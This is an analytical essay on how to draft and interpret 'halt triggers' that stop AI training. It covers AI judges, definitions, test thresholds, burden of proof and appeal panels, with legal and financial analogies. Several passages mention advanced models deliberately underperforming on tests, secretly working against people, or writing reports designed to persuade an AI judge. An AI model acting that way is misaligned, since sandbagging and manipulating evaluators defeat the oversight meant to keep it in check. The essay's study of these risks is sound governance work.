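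Some of this gain came from changing what a rule required. One original rule required a response to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The new version required it not to "promote or condone" them. A soup recipe arguably breaks the original rule, because it does nothing to oppose torture, but it plainly complies with the new one. He and colleagues asked seven people to compare the wordings and selected revisions that most of them thought kept substantially the same meaning. Even a change that small could matter in a halt trigger, because a developer has reason to look for any difference.

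The rewriting test also used only one judge model, which applied each of the twelve methods in turn. It shows that a rule can become less sensitive to the method, but not that different models would agree about it. All the models in the study were much weaker than the leading ones of late 2026. Better models should make fewer careless mistakes and may therefore agree more often. But when a text allows two readings, skilled readers may still disagree, as divided US Supreme Court decisions show. And if companies train their models on similar data, the models may agree because they share a bias.

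### What an AI judge could do well

OpenAI took more than three weeks to conclude that Astra met its Critical threshold. A language model acting as the judge could read the same evidence in minutes, but it could not shorten the tests that produced the evidence.

An AI judge would also be cheap, which changes Kaplow's comparison of rules and standards. If it cut the standard's cost per use in the earlier example from 10 to 0.5, half the rule's cost, the standard would be cheaper than the rule however often people used it. A drafter could then choose between them by error rates alone.

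Consistency is another advantage. Hartzog, Conti and colleagues (2015) mostly criticize automation in *Inefficiently Automated Law Enforcement*, but they accept that it can hold everyone to the same standard and reduce bias and abuse of discretion. Rival companies or countries could each keep an identical copy of the AI judge and its instructions, and check one another's results.

The most distinctive benefit is that drafters could examine the judge's readings before the trigger took effect. They could give it thousands of descriptions of imaginary models and see which ones it would halt. If they disliked its decision to halt the university's isolated model, they could change the wording. Developers could also ask it about a planned model before spending money on training. Human courts seldom give such answers in advance, and having them would give a broadly worded standard some of the predictability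 of a rule. But a developer could also try one description after another until the judge said it would not halt the model, so the operators would have to limit or record such questions.

### Objections to an AI judge

An official who misreads a rule may get a few cases wrong, but an automated system repeats the mistake in every case. Australia's "robodebt" system, which automatically checked for welfare overpayments, contained legal errors. The government wrongly claimed debts hundreds of thousands of times, and the resulting class action ended in a settlement worth more than A$1.8 billion. If every company used a copy of the same AI judge to apply a halt trigger, one misreading could let every dangerous model through.

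Freezing the judge also settles future questions "in the dark", a drawback that Hart described. Drafters who freeze a language model fix its answers to many questions that no person has considered, whereas those who write a list of features at least know what they have listed.

Whoever chooses the AI judge can influence the result. Suppose a model ought to be halted, and five AI judges are available, each with an independent 80% chance of answering correctly. The chance that at least one gives the wrong answer is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. A developer that could choose its judge after seeing the answers would probably escape the halt. The trigger should therefore specify the judge, its instructions and the number of runs in advance. But better models will soon make that judge obsolete, and someone will have to choose a replacement, perhaps while a company's model is close to the threshold.

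A more basic problem is that the judge may resemble the model it is judging. Halt triggers apply to the most advanced models, and an older judge may not understand what such a model can do or notice that it is deliberately doing badly on its tests. A newer judge, especially one from the same developer, may share the model's flaws. If the drafters fear that advanced models might secretly work against people, they have little reason to trust another advanced model to order the halt. The assessed model might also influence the evidence, for example by writing research reports designed to persuade the judge.

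Several judges from different developers would reduce these risks, particularly if training could continue only when all of them agreed that the trigger had not been met. Shared training data could still give them the same blind spot. Requiring agreement would also cause more needless halts.

### Keeping people in the process

Legal systems handle unreliable interpretation partly through appeals and precedent, and He and colleagues note that AI developers have few equivalents. Law enforcement has three stages: detecting a possible offence, deciding whether it is one, and acting on the decision. Hartzog and colleagues propose, as a general principle, that a government that automates one stage should deliberately keep human judgement in another. They worry that a program's designers must make every decision about context beforehand, so nobody can respond to circumstances when a case arises.

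Major League Baseball chose this kind of arrangement for 2026. Umpires call every pitch, and each team can appeal to the automated system until it has lost two challenges in a game. In a 2024 league survey, 54% of players and coaches preferred this to the alternatives, and only 8% wanted the system to make every call.

Software or an AI judge could stop the training as soon as it found a halt trigger's condition met, and a panel of people would then hear the developer's appeal while the run stayed stopped. The panel would have to publish its interpretation of the trigger, which the AI judge's operators would add to the judge's instructions. The first halt would be nearly as fast as a machine could make it. But the panel could reverse it, so the developer would shift to trying to influence who sits on the panel.

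## What drafting can remove and what it cannot

A panel that hears appeals against a halt will have less to decide if the trigger is well drafted. The specimen trigger, "Training of an AI model must stop once the model can do the work of a skilled AI researcher", leaves a lot open to interpretation, but a drafter can improve it clause by clause.

### Definitions

Most drafters would start by defining the terms:

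> "Model" means a set of weights, or any number of copies of it working together, with the tools they use. "Can" means at least half the time, after up to a week of fine-tuning. "The work of a skilled AI researcher" means choosing research problems, designing and running experiments, and reporting the results, as researchers at AI companies did in 2026.

The definitions remove several ambiguities. A group of 10,000 agents running the same weights now counts as one model, testers know they have to fine-tune it, and the comparison stays fixed in 2026 however the job changes. Other doubts remain, but they are now about the wording of the definitions. If a model picks its problems from a list that its developer supplied, people may disagree about whether it is "choosing" them.

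A definition can also cover things its drafters never meant it to. Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars in 2011, and defined artificial intelligence as the use of computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". *The governance misspecification problem* recounts that commentators soon noticed the law's definitions covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance, and the legislature had to repeal the law and write another. The new definition of research could have the same flaw. A small model that only varies the settings of a training run, keeps the best ones and writes up the result arguably chooses problems, runs experiments and reports on them.

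Definitions work better if rival developers share them. Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, collects complaints that company thresholds are too loosely worded to work as triggers. Critics thought, for example, that reasonable people could disagree about what counted as "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons in OpenAI's 2023 framework. Pistillo wants standards bodies to draw up a common list of precursory capabilities, the simpler abilities that make up a dangerous one. The paper also quotes the British government's recommendation of thresholds on which "multiple observers with access to the same information would agree". A common list would make such agreement more likely, though it could not include abilities that nobody had yet identified.

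### A number and a counting rule

The drafter next replaces "at least half the time" with a score:

> A model can do this work if it completes at least 60 of the 100 projects on the attached list. Testers must try all three attached test setups, spend up to $10,000 on computing for each project, and count the best score.

Nobody now has to decide how much of a researcher's work is enough to trigger a halt. The remaining doubts are about individual projects, such as the one that a model proves impossible.

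The new error comes from chance. Suppose a model has a 55% chance of completing each project, and success on one does not affect the others. In any one setup, it will score 60 or more about 18% of the time. If all three setups suit it equally well, the chance that it scores 60 or more in at least one is about 45%. A model with a 65% chance per project will fall short in any one setup about 12% of the time. A longer test reduces these errors. With 400 projects and a pass mark of 240, the first model would pass in any one setup only about 2.5% of the time, but the test would need four times as many projects.

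Numerical limits also go out of date. In 1991 the US government restricted exports of computers that could exceed 195 million theoretical operations a second. By the end of 2000 it had raised the limit to 85 billion, more than 400 times as high. By then, buyers could link ordinary computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, yet the government kept using theoretical operations per second as its measure until 2006.

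### Worked examples

An annex of examples can settle particular cases outright:

> The trigger covers an isolated university model that completes 60 projects, even if the university will soon delete the model. It does not cover a model that only varies the settings of a training run. If a model proves that a project is impossible, that project counts as completed.

Writing the annex also makes the drafters decide what they want, whereas the town in Hart's example had not decided what to do about toy cars. But people who apply the annex to other cases have to judge which features of an example matter. For example, a model might show that a project is possible but would teach nobody anything. This resembles proving the project impossible, since a good researcher would stop in either case, but the project is still undone.

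Examples can also mislead. If every example describes a single model, a developer may argue that the drafters did not have groups of agents in mind. The annex can state that its examples do not limit the definitions, but the examples then help less when a developer wants to know what falls outside the trigger.

### Alternative conditions

The trigger still misses the company whose chip-code model makes training ten times cheaper. The drafter can add other conditions, any one of which is enough:

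> Training must stop if the model (a) can do the work of a skilled AI researcher, (b) took more than 10^27 operations to train, or (c) has halved the cost of training other models within six months.

Condition (c) covers the chip-code model, and condition (b) needs a counting rule like the European Commission's.

Suppose a rule stops a model that meets any one of three conditions, and each condition misses 20% of dangerous models and wrongly stops 5% of harmless ones. If their errors are independent, the rule misses 0.8% of the dangerous models (0.2³) and wrongly stops about 14% of the harmless ones (1 − 0.95³). Joining conditions with "and" instead, as the final version of California's SB 1047 did with computing power and cost, spares more harmless models but misses more dangerous ones.

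The 0.8% figure is too low, because errors are rarely independent. For example, a new method that produced strong models with little computation might escape (b). If those models were also unlike any the testers knew, the testers might fail to get a good score from them under (a).

### Treating doubtful cases as met

A drafter who worries about the remaining gaps may add a default:

> If it is doubtful whether a model meets a condition, training must stop as if the model met it.

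This clause settles what happens when there is doubt, but someone must still decide whether there is enough doubt to apply it. Almost any powerful model will worry somebody, so the clause needs a threshold, such as a 10% chance that the model meets a condition. Assessors can then disagree about whether the chance is 8% or 12%. That dispute is less dangerous than the original one, because a mistake near the threshold usually involves a model that does not meet the condition.

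For the same reason, the clause makes wrongful halts more likely. Suppose assessors examine 100 models and have doubts about 20, two of which are dangerous. The clause stops those two and 18 others. If a missed dangerous model causes 10,000 units of harm and a needless halt causes 50, as in the earlier example, the clause prevents 20,000 units of harm and causes 900. If each needless halt caused more than about 1,100 units, the clause would do more harm than good. The clause would also give rivals a reason to raise doubts about whichever company was ahead.

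Anthropic used a default like this in May 2025, though it led to stricter safeguards rather than a halt. The threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training obtain, produce or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The policy at the time required Anthropic to apply the safeguards to any model that reached the threshold or that it had not yet found to be "sufficiently far below" it.

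Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains why the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the threshold. The model did clearly better than Claude Sonnet 3.7 on some tests related to these weapons, and some outside testers reported that it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tested before. Anthropic released it under the stricter safeguards and continued testing. It decided that Claude Sonnet 4, which had improved more modestly, did not need those safeguards. Staff therefore had to judge which of the two models was doubtful before the default could apply.

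Like Anthropic's later sabotage reports, the precaution was much less burdensome than a halt. The safeguards added moderate computing costs and blocked some legitimate questions, and the company could remove them if later tests showed that the model didn't need them.

A commenter on the post *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* asked how a model that had reached the level differed from one that the company treated as if it had, and whether the distinction meant that Anthropic had technically kept an earlier commitment. The distinction matters to a drafter because a duty that applies to models that *reach* a threshold may not apply to a model that merely receives the same safeguards. Adding "for all purposes" to the default clause would close this gap.

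### A burden on the developer

The drafter can avoid the search for doubt by making the developer prove its case:

> A developer may continue training a model beyond 10^26 operations only if it has shown, with 95% confidence, that the model does not meet any condition.

Under this clause, missing evidence is enough to stop the training, so a developer no longer gains from running few tests. Because of the threshold of 10^26 operations, makers of spam filters do not have to prove that their programs cannot do research.

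The doubt is now about what counts as showing that a model's chance of completing a project is below 60%. For a single setup on the 100-project test, the calculation is simple. A model with a 60% chance of completing each project would score 51 or less only about 4% of the time, so the highest score that is low enough is 51. Models that score between 52 and 59 must now stop too, although they are below the pass mark.

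Rare abilities are harder to rule out. Testers need about 300 failures in a row to show with the same confidence that a model succeeds at a task less than 1% of the time, since 0.99^300 is about 5%. At $10,000 an attempt, testing a single task would cost $3 million. The failures also prove little if the model was deliberately doing badly, which nobody can yet reliably rule out.

### A ban on evasion and a statement of purpose

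Developers might still keep within the words by rearranging their work, so the drafter adds another clause:

> No one may split, rename, copy or under-test a model in order to avoid this rule.

The clause covers a developer that copies a halted model's weights and trains the copy under a new name. It is less clear how to treat a developer that cuts a planned run from 1.2 × 10^27 operations to 9.9 × 10^26, since the cut avoids the rule in one sense but also complies with it. Because the clause depends on motive, a regulator could also punish one company for a design that a rival chose innocently.

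American export controls offer an alternative, which is to change the limit when companies design around it. After the government restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia modified two of its leading chips to comply and sold the new versions there. The Commerce Department banned those a year later, and waived the usual 30-day wait before the ban took effect. Gina Raimondo, the Commerce Secretary, said that if companies redesigned a chip around a limit, "I'm going to control it the very next day". The department did not have to prove that Nvidia had evaded anything, because it could change the limit. But Nvidia had already sold the modified chips, and a developer might similarly finish training a dangerous model before a regulator changed the limit.

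A statement of purpose helps with both kinds of case:

> The purpose of this rule is to stop AI from speeding up AI development beyond people's ability to check the results. Anyone applying doubtful words must choose the reading that best serves this purpose.

*The governance misspecification problem* recommends such clauses and argues that even judges who normally follow the text strictly must obey an explicit instruction to consider purpose. It concedes that there is little evidence on whether the clauses work.

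One difficulty is that people can describe the same purpose broadly or narrowly. A 1998 American copyright law banned the distribution of any technology or device designed mainly to decrypt copyrighted works. Congressman Howard Coble, one of its architects, said the drafters had aimed at "black boxes", physical devices used for piracy. Pirates used free software instead, and courts applied the ban to that software too. A clause giving the purpose as "to prevent piracy" would have supported those decisions, while one giving it as "to prevent the sale of black boxes" would have counted against them.

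Developers could also use the trigger's purpose to argue against its plain words. The university could say that its isolated model, which does the work of one researcher, does not threaten anyone's ability to check results. The drafter has blocked this argument by applying the purpose only where the words are doubtful, but the university may now try to show that the words are doubtful.

### A body with a deadline

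All these clauses leave questions that someone must answer, so the last one names who:

> The Halt Panel must decide any question about this rule within 14 days of a request from a developer, a tester or the regulator. Its decision is final. Training of the model in question must stop until the panel decides.

The clause settles whose reading counts, and the developer gains nothing by prolonging the argument. But a tester's unfounded request can now stop a harmless model for two weeks, and a hurried panel may make mistakes that nobody can correct.

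A deadline also needs a fallback in case the panel misses it, and here the fallback is that training stays stopped. SB 1047's fallback was milder. A state agency was to set new computing thresholds by January 2027, and the original ones would have stayed in force until it did.

In the United States, the legislature would also have to give the panel its power explicitly. The Supreme Court decided in *Loper Bright* (2024) that judges need no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* illustrates the change with a law on the energy efficiency of "small electric motors". In 2010 the Department of Energy read the term to include motors of up to 3 horsepower. Manufacturers sued, arguing that motors above 1 horsepower were too powerful to be small, and the court deferred to the department. A court today might choose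 between the two readings itself. Without clear authority for the Halt Panel, a court would likewise not have to accept its reading of "can".

### Two systems under the final draft

Suppose a company trains a model to write and check software, using 3 × 10^26 operations. This is above 10^26, so the company must show that the model meets none of the conditions. In its best setup, the model completes 22 of the 100 projects, which is too far below the pass mark of 60 to be bad luck. Its training used well under 10^27 operations, and the company's accounts show no fall in the cost of training other models. Testers and accountants had to establish these facts, but nobody had to choose between readings of the rule, and the panel never hears about the model.

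Suppose forty companies connect small models to an online exchange. The models sell one another solutions to design problems, and each adjusts its own weights slightly after every sale. Nobody directs them. None took more than 10^24 operations to train, and none can complete more than five projects alone. Within months, the exchange as a whole produces better training methods than any laboratory.

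The drafters feared this kind of acceleration, but the models on the exchange are not copies of one set of weights, and each is far too small for the burden of proof to apply. Nobody built the exchange to avoid the rule. The words most likely to bring the exchange under the rule are "with the tools they use". If the other models on the exchange count as tools, each small model can draw on all of them, and all forty companies may have a model that meets the trigger. Otherwise, none of them does.

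The panel could reason that the purpose favours the first reading. But a bank's simple chatbot might be able to send questions to a powerful research model owned by someone else, and the first reading would then require the bank to stop training it. The panel would need to distinguish the two cases, perhaps by whether the small model contributes to the research. The draft does not settle that distinction, so the panel would be making the kind of choice Hart described.

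The interim halt is also hard to apply. It requires training of "the model in question" to stop while the panel decides, but stopping one of forty models would hardly affect the exchange. Nobody can know which models must stop training without answering part of the question the panel is still deciding.

A drafter could respond by listing the familiar kinds of system and requiring permission for anything else. This is roughly how the US Toxic Substances Control Act works. The Environmental Protection Agency keeps a list of chemicals that companies have manufactured in the country, and any chemical not on the list counts as new and needs approval. Chemists can usually tell whether two samples are the same substance, but it is much harder to tell whether an exchange of forty small models is a new kind of system or forty examples of an old one.

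### How the swaps market decides that a borrower has defaulted

Financial markets have tried naming an interpreter in advance. A credit default swap is a contract in which one party pays a regular fee and the other pays compensation if a borrower, such as a company or government, defaults. The contract lists the "credit events" that require payment, including bankruptcy, failure to pay and some kinds of debt restructuring. Since 2009, committees under rules from the International Swaps and Derivatives Association (ISDA), the industry's trade body, have decided for nearly the whole market whether a credit event has occurred. Before then, the parties to each contract had to settle the question between themselves.

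In 2012 each regional committee had fifteen voting members, ten from banks that dealt in swaps and five from investment firms. The procedure for a disputed event was as follows:

1. A market participant submitted a question, and the committee decided whether to take it up.
2. The members voted, and at least 80% of them, or twelve out of fifteen, had to agree on an answer.
3. If they fell short, the question went to three outside reviewers.
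4. If more than 60% of the committee had supported one answer, the reviewers could overturn it only unanimously. Otherwise, two of the three could decide.

The committee for Europe applied these rules to Greece in March 2012. Greece was asking private investors to exchange their bonds for new ones worth much less. The European Central Bank had already swapped its own Greek bonds for others that would escape the loss. On 1 March the committee considered whether this special treatment was a credit event, and whether Greece had struck a deal with private investors that amounted to one. It unanimously answered no to both. Many investors were angry because Greece plainly could not pay its debts in full, but the contracts covered a restructuring only if it bound all the holders of a bond.

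On 9 March Greece announced that it would use a new law to impose the exchange on investors who had refused it. The committee met the same day and decided unanimously that this was a credit event. An auction ten days later valued the bonds at 21.5% of their face value, so sellers of swaps had to pay the other 78.5%, or about $2.5 billion in total after offsetting contracts.

The wording had settled much of the question, because using the new law was a public act on a known date. The committee still had to decide what the central bank's swap meant under the contracts, and the procedure gave everyone one answer within days. The committee's members had money at stake on both sides, since banks buy swaps as well as sell them. A panel drawn from AI developers would lack that balance if all of them wanted looser limits.

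The drafters had also not allowed for a bond exchange before the auction. The payment depended on the price of Greek bonds after the credit event, but by the day of the auction Greece had replaced most of the old bonds with new ones. The new bonds happened to trade at a price that gave buyers of swaps roughly the right compensation. ISDA changed its standard terms in 2014 so that later payments would not depend on luck.

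### Microsoft, OpenAI and artificial general intelligence

Under a contract between Microsoft and OpenAI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology if OpenAI built artificial general intelligence (AGI). In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, Willison (2026) traces the clause through the companies' public statements. In 2019 OpenAI agreed to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", a phrase about as open as the specimen trigger.

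According to The Decoder's summary of a report by The Information, the companies later added a requirement that the systems generate returns of around $100 billion or more for early investors. Willison quotes a version that required only "the ability to generate" such profits, so someone would have to predict whether a system could earn money it had not yet earned. Profit is also a poor proxy for intelligence, because a company could give away a highly intelligent system or earn a lot from an ordinary one.

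In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI. But the companies also made less depend on the panel's decision. Microsoft's rights to models and products would last through 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI, and its rights to confidential research methods would end in 2030 if the panel had not verified AGI by then.

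OpenAI had to declare AGI before the panel could act. This made sense in the contract, because OpenAI stood to gain from AGI and Microsoft needed protection against a premature claim. Under a halt trigger, the developer has the opposite incentive, so a panel that had to wait for the developer's declaration might never act. The draft therefore lets testers and the regulator bring questions to the Halt Panel.

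OpenAI confirmed in February 2026 that the terms had not changed, but they changed two months later. Microsoft (2026) announced that OpenAI's payments would continue through 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft kept its licence through 2032 but lost its exclusive rights. The announcement did not mention AGI, but Willison and Directions on Microsoft (2026), a firm that analyses the company, both concluded that the clause no longer applied. If they are right, the arrangement with the panel lasted six months.

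The companies tried a definition, a number and a named interpreter before settling on dates and a cap on payments. A date is about as close to self-executing as a contract term can be. Two companies dividing revenue can replace a disputed condition with a date if both accept the tradeoff. The drafter of a halt trigger has less freedom to do this, because a date is unrelated to what any model can do.

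### How much doubt is left

Even after nine devices, someone still has to decide whether the exchange of small models falls under the rule. The drafter's best reply is that this matters less than a sceptic might think. The rule settled the case of the software model without interpretation, and most assessments may be like that one. For the rest, the drafter has fixed in advance who decides, by what date and for what purpose, and the developer must wait for the decision. A company that interprets its own threshold can instead choose the reading, take its time and continue training.

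The reply is weaker if the few doubtful systems are also the most dangerous ones, which is quite likely when a trigger applies to the most advanced AI. Even then, the drafter could widen the interim halt, which did not cover the exchange because the clause applied only to "the model in question". The clause could let the panel name any system and order everyone connected with it to stop for 14 days, whether or not the trigger's wording covered that system. The panel could then respond promptly to an unforeseen system, though the response would not be automatic.

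Such a power would reasonably worry developers, since the panel could stop almost anyone. The drafter could require the panel to publish its reasons, end each order after 14 days unless the panel found that the trigger applied, and forbid a second order on the same facts. People would sometimes disagree about whether the facts were the same, but the system would already have stopped by then, and they would be arguing about whether the halt could continue.
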